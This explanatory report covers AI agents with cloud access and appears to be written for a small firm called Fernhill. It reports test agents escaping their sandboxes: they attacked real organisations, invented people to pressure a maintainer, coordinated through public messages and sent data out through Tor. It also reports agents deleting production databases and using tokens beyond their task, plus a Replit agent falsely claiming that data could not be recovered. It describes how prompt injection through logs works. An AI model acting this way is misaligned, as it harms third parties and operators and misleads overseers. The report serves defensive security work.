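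In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages on GitHub for others doing the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, isolating the sandboxes from one another achieved little while the agents could all write to the same place.

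The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had once considered the risk of open internet access acceptable and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access and is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to this kind of test. It will also check that tasks are solvable, because errors in some prompts had led agents to treat going beyond the rules as necessary.

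The shares of affected runs at AISI (about 8%) and Anthropic (six in 141,006) aren't comparable as rates of misbehaviour. AISI's runs were all online and all attempted one kind of difficult challenge, whereas Anthropic counted a wide range of runs in which a connection might have been possible.

### Meta and a shared supplier

Meta's case is the least documented. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident on 6 August, after a news site reported it. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Meta as saying that a mistake by Irregular gave a model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in a third party's service. The model also made changes inside the affected company's system, according to press accounts carried by KEYT. Irregular had informed Meta, which promised a full retrospective.

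OpenAI also had a separate incident with Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that a fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, much as in Anthropic's case. Irregular told Semafor that this was not a sandbox escape (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). That is accurate, but the models did enter companies' systems. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* covers the firm's own review, in which Irregular argues that tests need internet access to measure a model's hacking ability fully.

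| Case | Intended boundary | Actual boundary | Cause | Detection | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment | No internet access, and packages only from an internal mirror | The mirror gave agents the internet and a place to exchange messages | Unknown flaws in a shared service, and warnings that did not stop the tests | An alert on 19 July, 11 days after agents got online | MicroVMs, two network layers, no mirror, faster shutdown |
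| Hugging Face's production systems | Users' datasets cannot affect the workers that process them | Datasets could run code on workers with broad credentials | Flaws in dataset processing, and secrets that opened other clusters | Its own monitoring, by 13 July | Flaws closed, credentials replaced, stricter cluster rules, faster alerts |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | A simulated network with no internet access | An open internet connection | A misunderstanding that nobody checked | Reviews in July and August of runs dating back to January | Checks before each evaluation, live blocking, rules for outside testers |
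| AISI's test | Internet access, but no access to AISI's own systems | As intended | Few limits on what agents could do online | An alert about outgoing data, three days after the activity began | Narrower internet access, live monitoring, checks on tasks |
| Meta's test with Irregular | No internet access | An open internet connection | A configuration mistake by Irregular | Irregular told Meta | Meta announced an investigation |

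### Which lessons apply beyond these tests?

The cases involve several companies but are not fully independent, because all of Anthropic's incidents, Meta's and one of OpenAI's came from Irregular's environments. They are strong evidence that one tester's mistake can affect several laboratories, but weaker evidence of how often such mistakes happen across the industry.

The 2026 failures support testing a boundary from inside. Anthropic and Irregular each believed that the environment was offline, and trying to open one website from the sandbox would have shown that it wasn't. OpenAI's direct connections were blocked, so its staff would have had to test the mirror as well. The AISI case also shows that a correctly configured boundary can still be the wrong one if nobody has reconsidered it since the models improved.

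Broken tasks are another common factor. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when a model couldn't reach its intended target, and AISI's faulty prompts may have had a similar effect. Broken tasks don't fully explain the failures, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. But checking that a task can be completed takes little effort, and it now seems to improve security as well as the accuracy of scores.

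Ordinary monitoring was also useful. Alerts about unusual identity requests and unusual outgoing data exposed the activity at OpenAI and AISI, and none of them relied on tools designed to understand AI. But the alerts came late, and OpenAI's experience in June shows that an alert is useful only if somebody has both the authority and the willingness to stop the work.

How often the models attacked depends much more on the test conditions. The models ran without the filters that usually block hacking, often on tasks that told them to break into something. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its Codex product cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier level. Anthropic says that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products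 after the event, but such safeguards plausibly do reduce attacks. AISI's 8% is therefore a poor guide to how a coding assistant will behave in an office.

The cases still matter despite this. The agent that first tried to get past OpenAI's mirror was filling in a spreadsheet, and the one that left the first request for help was trying to get a protein database. Neither was in a hacking test, but both were in training, which also often lacks the safeguards of a finished product.

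Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The OpenAI case supports this view, since agents found new flaws in a service that the company had just repaired. The Irregular cases are evidence against it, because closing a connection would have been enough to prevent them. A company that hasn't checked its connections would gain more from doing so than from worrying about unknown flaws.

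Fernhill doesn't test hacking, but the model it fine-tunes on its research cluster also runs without a provider's filters. Before each training run, the two engineers could remove tasks that depend on missing files, and they could extend their scheduled connection tests to routes through the package mirror. They should also agree that whichever of them receives an alert may stop the run without asking the other.

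## What changes when a model can operate cloud resources?

The agents in OpenAI's July tests had to find or steal the credentials they used against production systems, whereas Fernhill gives its operations agent credentials. The agent has a role in the production account because it needs one to restart crashed servers and add machines, and every night a language model decides how to use that role.

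### How text becomes a cloud action

Suppose traffic to the booking service drops at two in the morning and the agent removes two of the service's eight machines. This takes five steps:

1. An ordinary program around the model, often called a *harness*, puts together a prompt. The prompt contains the agent's standing instructions, the latest traffic figures and a description of each tool the agent may use.
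2. The model produces text. Part of the text follows a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the resizing tool, the booking service and the number six. This is the tool call, and so far it is only text.
3. The harness recognises the format and runs the tool. The tool builds a request to the control plane and signs it with the agent's credential, which the model never needs to see.
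4. The cloud provider works out from the signature which identity sent the request and checks whether that identity has permission.
5. Two machines shut down. The harness adds the result to the prompt, and the model produces its next piece of text.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an agent to get its authority. The agent may have its own identity, as Fernhill's does, or a user may delegate their authority to it. With delegation, the provider's records may show an engineer's name beside the agent's action. In both cases, whoever issues the credential fixes the authority at that point, and the model usually can't see how much authority it has when it chooses a step.

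An agent's credential often allows far more than the task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant has about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and the tools work on every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools.

The provider can't make up for this by judging each request. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) lists the four parts of an AWS permission rule: an identity, an action, a resource, and whether to allow or deny. None of them concerns the purpose of a request, so the provider can't tell a removal based on a misread graph from a sensible one. Fernhill could add conditions, such as the network a request must come from, but the agent's reason appears only in the model's text. Even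 if the harness sent that text along, the provider couldn't check it.

### Reachable authority

An agent may be able to do far more than its role's permissions list shows, because some permissions let it obtain others. An agent's *reachable authority* is everything it can do with its own permissions and with every credential or role those permissions let it obtain.

To work it out, start with the set of permissions that somebody has granted, P₀. Find every role or credential that these permissions are enough to obtain, and add its permissions to get a larger set, P₁. Then repeat the search with P₁. In symbols, each round computes

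Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∪ {permissions of c : Pₖ is enough to obtain c}

where c stands for any role or credential. The process ends when a round adds nothing. It always does end, because an account has a finite number of permissions and no round removes any. Mathematicians call the final set a *closure*.

Take an agent with two permissions. It can create a job, and it can assign a role to a job. The first looks harmless because a job without a role can't change anything in the cloud. The second looks harmless because a role does nothing until some program uses it. In this invented account, the two together lead to full control:

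| Round | Newly reachable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Creating jobs and assigning roles to them | An engineer granted these permissions |
| 1 | Everything the deployment role can do, including reading stored secrets | The agent can create a job that runs under that role |
| 2 | Everything an administrator can do | One of the stored secrets is an administrator's key |
| 3 | Nothing | The administrator already has every permission |

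If jobs in the account could use an administrator role directly, one round would be enough. According to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, attackers can escalate their access using the AWS permissions to pass a role to a service and to assume a role. OpenAI's agents escalated their access in a similar way in July, when credentials they had collected let them open parts of the research network to the internet.

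An agent's full reachable authority is the right thing to examine before deployment because it shows the worst that the agent's access permits, even though the agent may never use, or even discover, most of that authority. It has to be recomputed regularly because it can grow without anyone changing the agent's role, for example when a colleague adds a new key to the stored secrets.

Some routes don't involve obtaining a credential. If an agent can edit a script that a deployment program later executes, it may get that program to run its own commands. Parkinson and colleagues include this in their similar notion of *effective authority*, which covers every operation an agent can cause a deployment to perform. The closure should therefore include programs that act on the agent's output, as well as roles and keys.

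Fernhill can't withhold the dangerous pair of permissions, because its agent creates machines when traffic rises and each new machine needs a role to reach the customer database. The authority the agent can gain therefore depends on which roles it may assign, a detail that is easy to miss in a long list of permissions.

### Programs, people and agents

An engineer can set permissions for an ordinary program by reading its code. Yeboah-Duako and Datta automated this with a tool that finds a program's calls to cloud services and works out the permissions they require. An agent has no such code. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent in effect writes many programs on the fly, so a fixed set of permissions has to cover every task it might get and will be too broad for almost all of them.

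Companies give people broad access too, but they can hold people responsible for how they use it. Parkinson and colleagues discuss earlier schemes that gave employees a limited budget for risky access. The designers expected employees to use it carefully because heavy use would attract an audit. The threat of an audit doesn't deter an agent, so such a limit works only if another program enforces it.

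Telling the model to respect a limit is a weaker form of control. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast models with the parts of a computer that conventional security relies on, which behave the same way every time. A check that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time would provide poor security, because an attacker can look for the requests that get through. It can also be hard to find a good place for a stricter check. Some agents operate a website through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish opening a report from deleting a database.

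If a person must approve each action instead, agents produce requests faster than that person can consider them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers were shown one clearly dangerous command per session, and only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

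Anthropic published these results while promoting an automatic reviewer. The testers also had no systems of their own at risk, so Fernhill's engineers would probably be more careful with their own database. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it is a bad sign for having one person approve an agent's actions all night.

### Error, overreach and injection

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes several reasons an agent can misuse its access, including honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and prompt injection.

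An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. One case in Anthropic's internal incident log seems to fit. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

An agent overreaches when it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Another agent in the log hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other access tokens. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. These steps can look like good problem-solving, which makes them hard to catch.

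Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face four months later are hard to classify. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, so it wasn't an honest mistake. It was overreach, though the word seems mild, because the agents were still trying to do well on the test.

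The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Better names for test and production systems should prevent some honest mistakes but won't stop an attacker, whereas a limit on the agent's permissions applies whatever the cause.

Prompt injection differs from the other two because someone else directs the agent. Security specialists call this a *confused deputy*, a program led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Fernhill's operations agent can restart its servers, so a stranger who can't may be able to get them restarted by putting text where the agent will read it. Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported case on GitHub in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

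Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the input separately, but a language model receives both as one stretch of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes current defences as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks one. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a warning that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

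Ignoring every instruction in outside text wouldn't work either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents learn to use tools from documentation, which is outside text full of instructions. An agent may also need to change its plan because of something it reads, such as a note that one bug depends on another. Whether the change is acceptable depends on who wrote the text and how large the change is, but agents often have little reliable information about the author.

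### Attacks through logs and alerts

An operations agent can be vulnerable to injection even if it reads machine records rather than strangers' emails, because strangers write parts of those records. For example, when a visitor to Fernhill's website types a username that doesn't exist, the server may copy the name into an error log, and the agent may read that log when it investigates the error.

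*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could control an agent this way. AIOps means AI for IT operations, and the records the agent reads are called *telemetry*, which includes logs, performance measurements and traces of requests. The attacker is assumed to know nothing about the company's internal systems and to have access only to its public website. The attacker sends requests that cause errors and contain a false explanation of those errors, along with a harmful "fix". The errors set off an alert, and the agent investigates and finds the attacker's explanation in the telemetry.

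The researchers ran the attack on three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. On each, they tested every combination of two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. The fixes were adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting. They tried each of the 36 resulting combinations five times.

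Of the 180 attempts, 90% succeeded. An attempt counted as a success if another model judged that the agent's proposed solution matched the attacker's. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors. The success rate was lowest, at 82%, for the hotel service, where an attacker could write only into recorded web addresses and the encoding garbled much of the text. GPT-4.1 detected the planted text more often than GPT-4o did, but 82.2% of attacks on it succeeded even with the more elaborate agent design.

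When the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, none worked, and in about half the runs the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures. The false diagnosis gave the agent a plausible explanation for the fault it was investigating, rather than ordering it to abandon its task. It also got past three tools designed to detect prompt injection. An engineer who reviews the agent's proposal may be fooled too, since going back to an earlier version is a normal response to a fault.

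The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. During set-up, a program sends requests containing a unique marker to the application, then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders can insert text. AIOpsShield builds templates for these records and, once the agent is running, replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same user always gets the same label, so the agent can still notice that one user caused a hundred errors. With AIOpsShield in place, none of the original attacks succeeded.

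This result is promising but has two limits. The shield protects only the records that the set-up search finds, so a new website feature could open a gap until somebody repeats the search. The shield also depends on outsiders' text being of little use for diagnosing faults. That is usually true of a mistyped username, but some operations agents also take alerts from support tickets or chat messages, where the agent needs the outsider's text to diagnose the fault.

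### What happens when agents have real tools?

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested injection with a wider range of permissions. Its test system, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 privileged tools in total, including tools that manage machines and databases on Alibaba's cloud. A model generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, then added a plausible reason to each malicious request. The researchers tested each ordinary request with five of the malicious ones, inserting one per run.

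The four tested models carried out the malicious request in 84.80% of runs. The rate was 90.55% when agents chose each step after seeing the previous result and 79.05% when they wrote a full plan first. A plan gives the agent something to compare a new instruction with. With a plan, GPT-5's rate fell from 90.2% to 71.2%, but DeepSeek-v3's rose slightly. Agents were somewhat more suspicious of requests to disrupt infrastructure or destroy data, especially when they had a plan, but still carried out most of them.

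GrantBox tests models without added defences, using attacks designed to be convincing, so its figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Newer models also seem much more resistant to such attacks. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 720 injection attempts on coding agents. On average, 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with Anthropic's automatic reviewer on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without OpenAI's reviewer and 5.83% with it.

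The testers had developed those attacks against an older Claude model, which may have given Anthropic's newer models an advantage. The scenarios also didn't involve server faults, so the results don't establish how a current model would treat a false diagnosis in a log. Still, the results make it unwise to quote 85% or 90% as the risk a company faces today.

### Choosing the more powerful tool

Agents also use more authority than they need even when nobody is attacking them. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios in which an agent has six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three have modest permissions. The other three have broader access, bypass a safeguard or change more than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and logs the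 change, or write directly to the database.

The first call to each modest tool fails with a temporary error, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the modest ones. Six of the 11 models made over-privileged choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

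Most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices came after errors. It chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one less powerful tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure tasks were among the worst for most models, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rate on them was 46.4%. Both findings are a concern for Fernhill, whose agent does infrastructure work and usually starts because something has already failed.

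General safety training didn't reliably help. One method taught Qwen2.5-7B to refuse far more harmful requests, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because a request like recording an employee's new manager is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark, also finds over-privilege in frontier models under ordinary conditions and identifies two behaviors behind it. When asked to change several items, a model picks a tool that covers all of them instead of using a narrow tool several times. A model may also choose a more powerful tool for an optional feature that the user never requested.

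Part of the problem may be that agents can't easily tell how powerful a tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios with a short privilege label on each tool. The labels lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. They also note that the original measure stops counting the choice of a powerful tool as a mistake once every less powerful one has failed, even though retrying any of those would have worked.

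The measure is strict in other respects. A human administrator who gets two errors late at night might also use the direct database command, and neither study tested people for comparison. The tools were also simulated, and real companies seldom offer six ways to do the same thing. The results are better evidence of how models choose between tools than of how often they cause harm.

### How many permissions go unused?

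These habits matter more when an agent's role contains permissions it doesn't need, and most roles seem to. Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined 789 open-source applications written for Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The averages are far higher because 184 of the applications used a wildcard, a symbol that can grant every action of a service or even of the whole cloud. In 699 of the applications, all the functions shared one set of permissions, so each function had the permissions that any of the others needed.

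Some of the excess permissions could lead to a more powerful role. By the researchers' classification, 93 applications had such permissions and only 19 needed them. The researchers' tool can miss calls that a program makes through third-party libraries, so it probably slightly overstates the excess. Open-source projects may also be less carefully configured than a bank's live systems.

Figures from companies' live clouds support this, although they come from firms that sell tools for managing access. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that 209 million identities in its customers' clouds used 2% of their permissions in 2023, and Microsoft considered half of the permissions they held high-risk. An earlier Microsoft report put the share in use at 1%. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's AI services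 can take on roles with seriously excessive permissions.

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers' permissions in business applications such as Salesforce, not in cloud control planes. Most of the unused 96% belongs to people who didn't open the application in 90 days. Those who did open it used 17% of their permissions, which is probably the better measure of how much access an active user could do without.

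An unused permission may still be necessary. Fernhill may go years without restoring its database from a backup, but somebody must be able to do it. Even so, the gap between the permissions employees have and those they use is large enough that copying an employee's permissions to an agent is a bad idea. Cyera argues that people's routines have kept most spare permissions idle, and that an agent has no such routines. This is somewhat overstated, since the best models in the tool-choice tests usually stayed with the less powerful tools. But even if an engineer at Fernhill hasn't deleted a database in ten years, an agent using the same role might delete one when it meets an error and looks for another way to finish the job.

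## What has happened when agents held production credentials?

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The accident has the fullest public record of any of its kind, because the company's founder and its hosting provider both published accounts within days.

### PocketOS

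The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in *staging*, a copy of a system where developers test changes before customers see them. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a hosting company. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway *volume*, a virtual disk.

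The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage in both staging and production. The agent sent one request, and Railway's control plane checked the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production database, and the backups disappeared with it. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old.

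On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Later reports differ on the date and the loss, but the first-hand accounts mostly settle both. The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote his post the next day, when three months of data seemed to be gone, and on Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has "all their data" back. PocketOS seems to have lost no data permanently, though the incident took up most of a weekend for the company and its customers.

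Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said the recovery took 30 minutes, counting from when the two men made contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Railway had the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, so some of them may have survived too.

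Crane blames Cursor because its safety rules didn't stop the agent. Crane also blames Railway for accepting the deletion without confirmation, storing backups on the volume they were meant to protect, and issuing tokens with no limits. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that it didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists, apart from a type meant for outside apps, restricts its holder to one kind of operation. A token for managing the domains of live services could probably still have deleted live data.

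Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests that programs sent directly to the control plane had no such delay. Railway knew this. An employee explains in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway help forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, that deletion by this route is immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to these requests and to the backups. Tom's Hardware took Railway's post as an admission of some culpability, which seems fair. PocketOS also erred by leaving a powerful token in an ordinary file and having no recent backup outside Railway.

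Other Railway customers can't rely on the same recovery. Around 27 April, in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, a customer named nouvic reported losing a database with more than 200 users and was told that Railway doesn't offer infrastructure-level snapshots. Another customer, docrocket-mad, later cited the PocketOS recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same check.

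### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and its reply spread widely. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as evidence from the agent itself.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other text, from the conversation so far, and an accusing question about the deletion makes an apology a likely continuation. The explanation may be accurate, but the rule the agent quotes fits the incident poorly. It prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, and doesn't mention cloud storage.

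ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane shared his screen, recommends relying on session logs instead. A log can show that the agent sent the deletion without first checking what was on the volume, but even a full log may not explain why. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, also concludes that the model didn't fail. That goes too far, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

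### Replit and a false report

In July 2025, another agent's account of its mistake nearly made the damage worse. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, but it ran a database command that wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

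SaaStr says it gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and that nothing in Replit's design could enforce a freeze. The warnings were only text in the agent's prompt. The agent also had direct access to production data, because Replit used the same database for preview, testing and live use. SaaStr hadn't realised this.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit had a backup and Lemkin recovered it. He told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim. An engineer who believes such a claim might give up on a recoverable database. The agent also said it had "panicked" and destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days.

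According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later clarified that the app was a demonstration, though the data in it was real. Press reports often describe the incident as the loss of a company's production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and a review. Replit began separating development databases from production ones and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

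### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was watching when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted his DataTalks.Club database. He was using the agent to move a different website to AWS. His own timeline, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), dates the accident to about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026, though some retellings use March, when the story spread.

Grigorev managed AWS resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them from written descriptions. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of what it has already created. The accident took several steps:

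1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform set-up that already ran the course platform. The agent advised keeping them apart, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. The state file was on an old computer. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates of live resources.
3. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer.
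4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use Terraform's command for destroying everything on the list, because this would be cleaner. The reasoning sounded right to Grigorev, who let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers, along with every automatic backup that Grigorev could see. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now pays about 10% more for a higher level of support.

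Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the deletion also required the agent to swap the state files and Grigorev to accept its plan. Grigorev calls the accident his own fault, which is generous to the agent, although its advice at the first step was better than his judgment. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

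The same loss could happen at Fernhill, which keeps its nightly backups in the same account as the customer database.

### Amazon and the Kiro agent

In mid-December 2025, an interruption at AWS affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The cause is in dispute. In February the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a live system. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

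Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The article also cites the Financial Times, which reports that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

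These explanations conflict less than the argument suggests. An excessively broad role made a deletion possible, and the agent then chose to carry out this one. Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand, but wouldn't necessarily have been as likely to choose to. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Its review of the incident is internal, so outsiders can't check what the engineer asked for or approved.

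The Decoder argues that Amazon's later safeguards, such as mandatory peer review for production access, fit poorly with its claim of simple user error. The argument is weak because peer review is also a standard remedy for human mistakes.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, which involved Amazon's assistant Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement seems to be about where it took place. In March Amazon rejected a separate report about outages on its shopping site, but acknowledged that in one of them an engineer had made a change based on inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

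### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q

An attacker can also use an agent's access without stealing its credentials. Amazon Q Developer runs in an engineer's code editor and may be able to use the files and cloud credentials on the engineer's computer. In July 2025, someone inserted instructions for deleting users' files and cloud resources into its code, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

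AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public code, and version 1.84.0 automatically included the change. Engineers who installed that version received the malicious code from Amazon.

AWS found that the code did no damage because a syntax error prevented it from running. In a statement quoted by SC Media, the attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, none of Amazon's safeguards stopped the release. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

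AWS's first public account was misleading. On 23 July it wrote only that somebody had "attempted" a change and that no end users were affected. Two days later it updated the bulletin to say that the extension had carried the malicious code to users. In *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, McLaughlin criticised the delay.

### An oversized cloud bill

An agent with permission to create resources can do harm without deleting anything. In May 2026, one tried to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running parts of the internet. It rented oversized machines on AWS and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours (Wiggers, *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*). The original account is titled *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), but "bankrupted" is probably an exaggeration.

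Lan Tian's post estimates how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ private internet addresses. A scanner checking a billion addresses per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, so no number of rented machines would make a complete scan possible. A person might have done this calculation before renting any machines. Other sections are titled "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", which suggests that people on the network misled the agent and may have added to its bill.

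The missing safeguard was a timely limit on spending. Wiggers reports that billing information arrives about a day late, after this agent had already spent the money. A thief can exploit the same delay. A three-person agency was billed $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to run Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock service.

### Cases from the second half of 2026

These accidents still happen with more capable models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

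In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish reality competition. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the agent had access to the production server. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports that the premiere was postponed and "hundreds of days" of work were lost. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, also treats the agent's role as reported rather than established. Without a first-hand technical account like Crane's or Grigorev's, this case is much weaker evidence about which safeguard failed.

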